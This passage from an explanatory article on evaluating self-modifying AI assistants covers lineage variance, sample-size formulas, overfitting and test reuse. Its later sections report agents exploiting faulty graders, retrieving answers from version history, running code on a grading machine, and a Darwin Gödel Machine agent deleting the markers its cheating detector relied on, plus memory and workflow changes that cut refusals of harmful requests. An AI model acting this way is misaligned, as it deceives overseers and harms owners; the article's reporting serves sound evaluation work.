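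To estimate σ² and τ², a tester runs several lineages and tests each final version M times. The average variance among tests of the same version estimates σ². The variance among the versions' average scores overestimates τ² because each average still includes some random variation from the tests, so the tester subtracts σ²/M. The tester can't estimate τ² from only one lineage.

Zeng and colleagues measured these quantities in 1,030 lineages, using seven self-modification methods and six models. Four of the methods change text such as prompts, skills and memories, three change the harness, and none changes the model's weights. The four benchmarks were ALFWorld (simulated household chores), SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks), OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The team skipped some combinations of method, model and benchmark because they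 were too expensive. For each of the others, they produced 8 or 16 lineages and tested each lineage's final version 8 or 16 times.

The standard deviation of the evaluation noise, σ, ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation between lineages, τ, ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. For a single lineage tested once, the typical combined standard deviation was between 1.7 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

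### Calculating the number of lineages

Suppose a tester wants to compare two methods and runs N lineages of each, testing every final version once. The difference between the two averages has variance 2(τ² + σ²)/N. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% significance level, the gap must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard deviation of that difference. The 1.96 guards against mistaking luck for a real gap, and the 0.84 guards against missing a real gap through bad luck. Rearranging gives

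N ≥ 2 × 2.80² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

On Terminal-Bench, the combined standard deviation is about 4.1 points. For a true gap of 3.4 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 16.8 / 11.6, or about 23 lineages of each method. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap would quadruple the number of lineages needed.

The 3.4 points are the median lead in published work. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and compared each proposed method with its strongest competitor. The middle half of the leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the papers reported an error bar or variance estimate for these results, and only six of the 171 results averaged more than one lineage. The scarcity of reruns in the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng points the same way. These are the numbers of lineages per method needed to detect gaps of each size:

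| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

These figures use the median variance on each benchmark, and some methods vary much more. The prompt-rewriting method GEPA, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, had a τ of 6.0 and a σ of 3.6 on Terminal-Bench. If two methods both varied this much, detecting a 3.4-point gap between them would take 67 lineages of each.

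Zeng and colleagues also simulated the usual results table, with one lineage per method, each tested once. Among the four methods that change text, the best one ranked first 73% of the time on ALFWorld, 67% on SpreadsheetBench, 51% on OfficeQA and 33% on Terminal-Bench. Picking at random would succeed 25% of the time. The low Terminal-Bench figure is a serious problem for a paper whose main claim is that its method is the best. It matters less to someone who only wants a good assistant, because with DeepSeek-V4-Flash the best of the four methods beat the unmodified agent by only about one point.

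### Choosing changes by noisy scores

When an assistant modifies itself by keeping the changes that score best, the same noise affects which changes it keeps. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 skills and tested each repeatedly on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave selection methods the results of one or two attempts per skill and task, and used the remaining attempts to judge the choices. Given two skills, a selector that relied on one attempt picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The selection rules from two published methods were right 48.6% of the time with two attempts, and language models that read a record of the agent's work were right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

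The selectors had real differences between skills to find. In a separate set of 100 skills, the team took the best skill for each task. Even with 100 identical skills, the top score would be high by luck, so the team simulated that case and found that the real skills scored 3.4 points higher. Both experiments used one model and one benchmark, so selection may work better elsewhere.

Bad choices accumulate over many rounds. *PACE* (2026) describes the usual rule, which accepts any change that raises the score, as many comparisons against the same noisy set of tasks. When Zeng and colleagues retested the versions from 32 lineages, average gains that had appeared to be between 6.9 and 9.0 points turned out to be between −3.2 and +0.4. The lineages also drifted apart, although they had all started from the same version. Noisy scores send each lineage in a different direction, so part of τ² comes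 from σ².

Averaging repeated attempts before accepting a change seems to help. In a further experiment, the team averaged 16 attempts per task instead of relying on one. The average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best lineage's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version sometimes got a lucky score of around 80%, and progress stopped because later versions couldn't beat it. But averaging 16 attempts takes 16 times as much compute per check.

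### How much an unchanged assistant varies

Evaluation noise also affects agents that don't modify themselves. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested such coding agents on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores from the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

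Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file while the other searched the whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

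These agents had no lineages, so τ is zero and the formula needs only σ. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A smaller test needs more runs because luck averages out less over fewer tasks. The Terminal-Bench experiments had only 53 test tasks, which probably explains much of their extra noise.

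An average can also conceal whether the assistant fails the same tasks every time or different ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose measuring this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between repeated attempts at the same task. A value near 1 means that the task largely determines the result, and a value near 0 means that luck does. They ran 64 attempts per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63.

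Mustahsan and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-5, although the researchers conclude that GPT-5 was both more consistent and more capable. The variance between attempts at the same question works out at about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o varied less because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 had a higher ICC because it could reliably answer some questions and not others, which increased the variance between tasks. The researchers also recommend publishing the variance within each task, which is a safer guide to consistency than the ICC.

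The same ratio is useful for lineages. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points between lineages (τ) and 3.8 points between repeated tests of the same version (σ), the combined standard deviation is about 4.1 points and τ²/(τ² + σ²) is 0.13. Differences between lineages then account for only 13% of the variance in single scores, so averaging several tests of each final version will remove most of that variance.

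### Differences that more trials won't remove

Repeated trials average out random variation, but they don't remove a difference that favours one side every time. For example, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 while changing only the computing resources available to each container. The model scored six percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest.

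At the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that briefly exceeded its memory allocation, and 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the allocation cut those errors to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources let the agent use methods it couldn't use before, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

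If a tester runs the self-modifying assistant on a machine with more computing resources than the unchanged one gets, even 100 lineages of each will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it carefully, that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when demand is high. A similar effect might explain why three harnesses in EvoLink-Bench scored higher in the Evolving condition although they had saved no changes.

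Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops, and advises testers to spread runs over several days. It also suggests treating leads of less than three points sceptically unless the resources are known to match. A self-modifying assistant may need more computing resources as its own memory grows, so the tester should record how much each version uses.

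### At least once or every time?

One success in several attempts was enough for the hacking agents in *CyberEvolver*, but the owner of an office assistant usually needs it to succeed every time. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If an assistant solves a task in c of m recorded attempts, the estimates for that task are

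pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, an assistant that files a difficult invoice correctly in six of ten attempts has a pass@3 of 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and a pass^3 of 20/120, or 17%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of bugs on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every bug had been equally difficult, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some bugs and nearly always fails others.

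Neither measure applies directly to a task stream. Both assume repeated attempts under the same conditions, but the assistant has different notes in each lineage by the time it reaches the fortieth invoice. A tester can get a valid pass^k for a saved version by freezing it and giving fresh copies the same held-out tasks. Testing only the final version this way is cheaper than repeating every task throughout the stream. Ye and colleagues considered attempting every task three times within each of three runs, but this would have cost nine times as much as the usual single run.

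The proportion of lineages that succeed also matters. If eight lineages out of ten end up better than the unchanged assistant, an owner who installs the assistant once has roughly an 80% chance of benefiting. Reporting only the best of the ten is in effect reporting pass@10. This is misleading for an owner, who gets only one lineage, but reasonable for a developer who plans to run ten and release the best, provided that the final score comes from tasks not used to choose it.

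### An analysis plan

For the invoice assistant, a sound comparison could go like this:

1. Decide what counts. Before starting, choose the main score and the smallest improvement that would matter to the owner. Run a few trial lineages to estimate σ and τ, and use the formula to set N.
2. Build matched pairs. For each pair, take one starting snapshot and one task order. Run a self-modifying copy and an unchanged copy on them, using the same model version and resource limits and alternating which one goes first.
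3. Shuffle the order between pairs. Keep tasks in sequence where one depends on another, as when a refund follows a payment.
4. Test each final version several times on the same held-out tasks.
5. Count failed runs. If the assistant breaks its own harness or runs out of time, its unfinished tasks score zero. If the failure came from the testbed, such as a power cut, repeat the whole pair under a rule written in advance, and report how often this happened.
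6. Calculate one difference per pair, then resample whole pairs.
7. Publish every lineage's score, the estimates of σ and τ, the task orders, the resource limits and the full cost, including failed runs and rejected changes.

Pairing helps because both copies process the same difficult invoices, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The remaining variation comes mostly from chance differences between attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. However, Mustahsan and colleagues show that a fixed number of attempts gives a more precise average when spread over more tasks, and that repeats are worthwhile once new tasks run out.

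The resampling in step 6 is a bootstrap. With 12 pairs, the tester draws 12 at random, allowing the same pair to come up more than once, and averages their differences. After doing this 10,000 times, the tester reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing individual invoices instead would treat them as independent and make the range too narrow.

With very few pairs, even this method gives too narrow a range, and a sign-flip test is more reliable. If self-modification had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the tester compares the observed average with the averages produced by every possible combination of signs. Five pairs have only 32 combinations, so even if all five favour the self-modifying copy, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. With six pairs, it can be as low as 0.03. The test therefore needs at least six pairs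 to give a significant result, and six will be enough only if the effect is large and consistent.

A larger study can use a mixed model, which estimates the effects of the assistant, the task and the lineage together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with simple averages for ordinary benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency that published it, also urges evaluators to define which accuracy they are measuring. Accuracy on all the invoices that such a firm might receive is harder to estimate than accuracy on these particular invoices, and needs a wider margin of error.

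### What if enough lineages cost too much?

One objection to running 23 lineages of every method is that it would take too much compute. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on Terminal-Bench, one lineage used about 43 million tokens, so 23 would use about a billion before any final testing. Simulating a month of office work could use more.

Repeated trials are sometimes affordable. A complete WebArena run with GPT-5-mini cost Ye and colleagues about $25. Judging by the variation in their six runs, about a dozen lineages with memory and a dozen runs without it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.4 points, and would cost around $600. A study of agents on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the next section discusses, ran 27 lineages.

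Where lineages are expensive, a tester can often manage with fewer by testing each final version more than once. This replaces σ² in the formula with σ²/M, and for the median gap it cuts the number of lineages on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about three. Extra tests also cost money, so the best compromise depends on prices. If a lineage costs E and a test costs V, the cheapest design uses about (σ/τ) × √(E/V) tests per lineage. Suppose σ is 3.8 points, τ is 1.5, the gap is 3.4, and a lineage costs as much as 20 tests:

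| Tests of each final version | Lineages needed per method | Total cost per method, in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 483 |
| 4 | 8 | 192 |
| 11 | 5 | 155 |
| 32 | 4 | 208 |

Testing each lineage eleven times cuts the cost by about two thirds. These small numbers are slightly too low, because the formula assumes that the tester knows the variances. Adding one or two lineages per method would correct for that. The saving is smaller when lineages differ more from one another. On ALFWorld, retesting could not reduce the requirement below about nine lineages.

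A tester can also stop early when the answer becomes clear. Checking an ordinary p-value after every lineage is not a valid way to decide this, because one of the checks will eventually look significant by luck. *PACE* develops a sequential test that remains valid however often the results are checked. It uses the test to decide whether an agent should accept a change, but the same principle works for comparing methods.

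Measurements that need fewer trials can help with diagnosis. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues recorded how often an agent could see the error messages from its own checks. The variance from evaluation noise was 13 to 57 times smaller in this measure than in the pass-or-fail result. For the invoice assistant, a similar measure might be how often it opens an invoice to read the printed date. Such measures may explain a result but can't replace it, because an assistant can check carefully and still file invoices in the wrong place.

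If running even five or six lineages isn't feasible, the remaining option is what the census calls a product claim. Testing one lineage repeatedly on new invoices can show that this version of the assistant is better than the one the owner started with, but not that the method would work again.

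## When does a higher score not mean a better assistant?

Running more lineages helps a tester rule out luck, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the invoice assistant now files seventeen of the twenty test invoices correctly every time. It may have learned only where those suppliers' invoices go, and be no better at filing invoices from new suppliers. The tester may have tried thirty versions of the filing rule and kept one that happened to suit those twenty invoices. Or the assistant may have put a copy of every invoice in every folder, which would satisfy a verifier that only checks whether the right folder contains the invoice.

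### Fitting the practice tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover by experiment. An agent sees coloured grids and a list of possible actions, but nobody tells it what the objects are or how to finish a level. It earns credit for completed levels, but less if it needs more actions than people did. The maximum score is 100.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used these games to test whether a language model can build a harness and then improve it. They ran three lineages for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. In each lineage, the model wrote a harness with a fixed coding tool and played five development games through it. It then read the records of those games, rewrote the harness, and repeated the process once. The 27 lineages produced 81 saved versions, all of which also played twenty held-out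 games whose results the model never saw.

The study measures overfitting with what it calls the harness adaptation gap:

G = [D(H₂) − D(H₀)] − [T(H₂) − T(H₀)]

where H₀ is the first harness, H₂ is the harness after two revisions, D is the average score on the development games and T is the average on the held-out games. Scores rose by 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 on the held-out games, a gap of 5.62 points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. The interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped on new games at all. Held-out scores rose in 15 lineages and fell in 12.

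Picking lucky versions can't explain the gap, because the comparison always used the last version, regardless of its score. The two sets of games also started out about equally hard, with average scores of 26.13 and 24.54. The most likely explanation is that the revisions suited the five development games the model had studied, but those games may also have been unusually easy to improve on. Score changes varied widely between games. Averaged over all lineages, scores rose by 20.44 points on one held-out game and fell by 15.03 on another. Leaving out one development game at a time produced gaps between 3.02 and 7.84 points, so the gap's direction is more certain than its size.

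The models changed the harness every time, although they were free to leave it alone, and each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore tried keeping whichever of a lineage's three versions had scored best on the development games. This raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. The rule kept the original harness in nine lineages and cut the number that got worse from 12 to five. Development scores exaggerated the improvement but were still useful for choosing a version. The researchers thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, and its advantage over keeping the last version is uncertain, so it needs a fresh test.

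A lower running cost was no better a sign of progress. Of the 18 lineages whose harness became cheaper to run, only five gained at least five points on the held-out games. In one lineage, the cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18 and the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

Results can be better when the practice tasks are more varied. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), agents rewrote their harness after batches of tasks from five benchmarks, including customer service, software repair and questions about documents. Xu also limited how many lines an agent could add each round, because in early runs without a limit the harness filled up with patterns that held only for individual tasks. On held-out tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 points and GLM-5.3 gained 5.26. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than 4.5 points in each of three separate lineages.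 But GLM-5.3-Flash gained only 1.93 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished with a lower score than its starting harness. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that variety caused the better results.

### Using the same test too often

Held-out tasks gradually become a less independent test if their scores guide the assistant's development. Suppose the tester hides a batch of invoices from the assistant, scores each new version on them and keeps the version if the score rises. After fifty rounds, some of the surviving changes suit this batch in particular, even though the assistant never saw the invoices while modifying itself.

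*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false promotion" for when a system accepts a change that doesn't really improve it. The paper attributes false promotions to lucky scores, repeated testing, and building later candidates on earlier results from the same tasks, which fits the candidates to those tasks.

Standard corrections for multiple testing account for the greater chance of a lucky high score when many candidates are tested. They assume that nobody used the test results to design the candidates, but a self-modification loop uses earlier results to design later candidates.

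Their method, REUSE, offers a guarantee that covers all three causes. The tester chooses an error rate α, such as 5%. With probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the whole run is then a real improvement on the kind of work that the test represents. The guarantee depends on two assumptions:

- The test tasks are a random sample of that work, and nobody used them during development.
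- The improver learns only which candidate the test accepted, if any. It never sees the scores or which tasks went wrong. It can learn anything it likes from separate practice tasks.

For each candidate, the tester counts n₊, the tasks on which only the new version succeeds, and n₋, the tasks on which only the old version succeeds. If the new version is no better, each of these M = n₊ + n₋ disagreements is at best a coin toss. The p-value is therefore the chance of at least n₊ heads in M tosses. REUSE compares it with a limit based on

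δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (a + 1)(a + 2) × C(t − 1, a) × Kᵃ⁺¹]

where t is the round of testing, a is the number of changes already accepted, and K is the number of candidates in each round. C(t − 1, a) × Kᵃ is the number of different sequences of decisions that could have led to this point. Because the improver learns only the decisions, each sequence leads to candidates that the test tasks had no other part in shaping. REUSE can therefore treat the problem as a very large number of ordinary tests and divide the error allowance among them. By default, half of δ goes to the test and half to a running estimate of the least that the system has improved.

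In the first round, with a single candidate and α = 0.05, δ is 0.0125 and the limit for the test is 0.00625. Suppose the new filing rule corrects six invoices and spoils none. The p-value is (1/2)⁶, or 0.016, so the rule would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails this one. With eight corrections it would pass. By the tenth round, if REUSE has already accepted two changes, the limit is about one in two million, and a change that spoils nothing must correct at least 21 invoices to pass. A batch of twenty is too small for that, so the method needs a large test set.

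Sun and colleagues tested it on a simpler problem than running an assistant. A language model repeatedly adjusted a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and each method had 30 runs. A separate set of 50,000 examples showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement. These are some of the results with 2,000 test examples:

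| How the system accepts changes | Accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Highest score wins, starting from any of the four best versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Ordinary 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

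The 89 false promotions were 20.7% of the changes that method accepted. With a larger test set of 10,000 examples, the simple highest-score rule still made 71 false promotions, while REUSE again made none.

False promotions did little lasting harm in this experiment, since the highest-score rule did as well as REUSE by the end. Dividing the 5% equally also produced no false promotions, although that method ignores how candidates adapt to earlier results. The experiment therefore supports strict testing in general more than REUSE's particular correction.

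REUSE improved the program much more than the equal division did, but probably because the model used the test set sparingly. It built up changes in a draft, checked them on separate development data, and submitted the draft to the real test only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test a candidate in every round, it accepted only one change per run on average. For an owner, this suggests trying several changes on practice invoices and saving the sealed batch for a version that already looks much better.

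### Satisfying the grader

Papers on self-modification report gains of 20 or 40 percentage points, which luck rarely produces. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest of these gains on twelve benchmarks, using three models. They read the prompts and skills the agents had developed, found the instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain, and gave that one sentence to the original agent. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs with a gain above three points, the sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

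Most of the sentences exploited a fault in the grading. For instance, the version of SpreadsheetBench released with one method read spreadsheets without calculating the formulas, so it counted every formula as an empty cell. Agents learned to type in the numbers instead. In LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice maths test, 85 questions had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer every time.

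The team then repaired the faulty evaluations, either by restoring the official grading or by accepting any answer with the right meaning, and scored the same agents again. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. These are some of the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | What the faulty grading rewarded | Original gain | Gain from one sentence | Gain after repair |
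|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Typing numbers instead of formulas | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Giving only a whole number | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Choosing the "stronger result" option | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | Leaving out units and explanations | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA (research questions) | Giving the shortest possible answer | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |

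A single sentence describing the trick scored lower on LiveMathematicianBench than the skill an agent had developed, because the model often didn't follow the sentence. The skill included a long argument for the trick and repeated the trick just before the final answer.

Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, between 5.5 and 7.6 points remained after the repair because the agents had become better at finding relevant articles. The team found no fault in the grading on four of the twelve benchmarks. The team chose each sentence after reading what the agents had written, so the audit shows that one sentence was enough to produce most of a gain, not that everything else was useless. The audit covers only the largest gains, so it is weak evidence about small ones.

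An assistant that learns the expected answer format can score higher without getting better at mathematics. The change can still help an owner who wants a bare figure. Typing a spreadsheet total as a number instead of a formula is worse, because the total won't change if the owner later corrects an invoice amount.

Noisy scores make a self-modification loop more likely to find this kind of fault, because they hide small, real improvements but not a trick that works on nearly every task. On SpreadsheetBench, typing numbers instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points with the faulty grader, and every run of one method with GPT-5.4 nano found this trick. After the repair, it still added about six points because the new grader couldn't calculate some formulas, but only two of 12 newly developed versions kept it.

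### Removing the evidence

An assistant that can edit its own code may be able to remove the evidence that a grader relies on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case. Its coding agents rewrote their own code, and the best one solved 50% of the bugs in its SWE-bench tests, up from 20% for the original. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a record of running a program's tests and passing them. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix this.

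The harness inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a record of tool use, and the grader counted this as a false report. Over 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, in a lineage that tried measures such as deleting invented tool results. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. This left the grader with nothing to detect, so choosing by score would have favored version 114 over version 96.

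The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which cheated this way more often when they could see it. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the agents could still edit the code that contained the markers. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the team caught the problem quickly because the system recorded every change.

Cheating can also fall as an agent modifies itself. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their research agents gamed the scoring when writing fast programs for graphics chips, a kind of task the researchers had not used to choose versions. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the version from step 85, compared with 39% for the agent built by engineers. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the fall.

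### Looking up the answers

Even a sound grader can give credit for the wrong ability if the assistant can find the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. SWE-bench Pro asks agents to fix real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution often exists online or in the project's version history. Cursor had a language model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. The model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the version history in 9%.

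Cursor then removed the version history and blocked network access except to sites for installing software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's score fell much less than the 63% might suggest, so it could probably have fixed many of those bugs without help. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

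The effect on comparisons between versions may matter more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary set-up but by only 6.0 in the restricted one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. The same could easily happen within one lineage if an assistant found an answer in the version history and saved a skill for looking there first. Its score would then rise from task to task as if it were becoming a better programmer.

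The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes agents finding fixes through the version history and the network, and the organisation patched the dataset. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that a model it was training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, which would have put it at the top of the public rankings. Staff became suspicious because the model had not improved on other benchmarks, and they traced the jump to version history left in the test environment. A second benchmark with different data and a different grader is a useful check on any sudden gain.

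### Protecting the test

The simplest protection is to withhold the final test until development is over. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that rewrite harnesses, provides 160 tasks that the model can use as often as its budget allows. It reserves another 448 for a final test, which takes place only after the harness is frozen. If the tester uses the result to guide further changes, the next version needs new test tasks.

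Adding the grader after the assistant has finished is also safer. Xu puts the reference answers and grading tests into the environment only at that point, and Cursor restores the version history only for scoring. With a self-modifying assistant, the tester should also copy the finished work to a clean container, because a program the assistant left running could alter the tests once they are added. An assistant can sometimes reach even a grader outside the sandbox. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair work, reports that in an early version of a task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine.

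A second, independent grader can catch exploits that the first one misses. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that develops programs over many generations. When a program passes its tests, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't build later versions on a program that fails this check, so an exploit caught this way can't spread through the run.

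Checking the scoring rule in advance is useful but less reliable. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. A critique agent looked for common loopholes before each run and was good at finding them, but new ones still often appeared during the run. One user found that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Users responded by watching a trial run, changing the scoring rule and starting again. For the invoice assistant, a second grader could expose the trick of putting a copy in every folder by counting the copies of each invoice. But if the assistant learns the second grader's verdicts, it may adapt to that grader too.

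The last defence is to read the transcripts. Xu used a script to flag suspicious behaviour in every evaluation run and had other agents check the flagged runs. They confirmed no cheating, but they would have missed any that the script didn't flag. Cursor hides the result from the reader, which is worth copying because knowing that an attempt passed could affect the judgement. *Incident-Arena* uses a language model to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, such as looking for solution files, and 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, in which the agent sets out to pass the checks without making the intended repair. A successful exploit also earns the reward. Keeping these counts separate would help a tester compare two versions of an assistant, because a new version might cheat no more often than the old one but succeed at it more.

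Comparing the assistant's saved files before and after each trial also helps. An instruction in AGENTS.md to put a copy of each invoice in every folder would be easier to spot than the same behavior spread across hundreds of tool calls.

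## Does the assistant become less safe as it changes?

An assistant can get better at its job and less safe at the same time. Suppose the owner thanks the invoice assistant when it pays a supplier quickly and complains when it stops to ask a question. The assistant saves a note that the owner values speed. A month later, someone emails to ask that a supplier's next payment go to a new bank account, and the assistant sends the money there without checking. A tester who scores only the filing would see steady improvement over that month.

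### Adding a safety test

To catch this, the tester needs a set of safety tasks, such as an email with changed bank details or a request to forward confidential figures. Read-only copies of the assistant attempt these tasks before the task stream begins and at each checkpoint. The set should also include ordinary requests that look slightly risky, because otherwise an assistant that learned to refuse everything would appear safest.

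As a control, a second copy goes through the same stream in the Frozen condition, with its updates switched off. If U is the share of safety tasks on which a copy acts unsafely, the change associated with self-modification is

[U(evolving, after) − U(evolving, before)] − [U(control, after) − U(control, before)]

If the evolving copy goes from 5% to 25% and the control from 5% to 10%, the difference is 15 percentage points.

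The result also depends on what happens to the assistant between the two tests:

| Experience | Example | What a rise in unsafe actions would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless work | Ordinary invoices and neutral comments | Learning the job weakens the assistant's caution |
| Biased feedback | The owner praises speed and complains about checks | The assistant learns to take risks that please the owner |
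| Planted material | A stranger's email gets the assistant to save a false rule | An attacker can change the assistant's later behaviour |

The first two are kinds of drift, which happens in ordinary use without anyone intending harm, and the third is an attack. A filter that blocks instructions from strangers might stop the attack, but it would not keep the assistant from drawing a lesson from its owner's thanks.

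### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made the first broad study of the problem in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call self-modification that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution", and they looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps through which the harness calls the model). The agents mostly wrote software, operated a computer or played roles such as customer-service worker.

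For memory and workflow, the main results were:

| What changed | Measure | Before, or without memory | After | After, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of software repairs | Refused harmful programming requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of software repairs | Carried them out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of rewarded shortcuts | Took a shortcut against someone's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
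| Workflow | Refused harmful programming requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried them out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first two rows describe SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through the bugs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and condensed its experience into strategies. With those strategies in its input, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. This is troubling because fixing bugs is harmless work. But the comparison is with an agent that had no added text, so part of the drop could come from a longer input, or from text that primes the model to complete programming tasks.

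The workflow result is easier to explain. A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to solve small programming problems. The best workflow it found has a harmless-looking design, in which the model writes three separate answers and a selection step chooses one. When the request is harmful, one answer may only appear to comply while another complies fully, and a selection step that favors detailed answers can choose the harmful one. The starting workflow already carried out more than half of the harmful requests.

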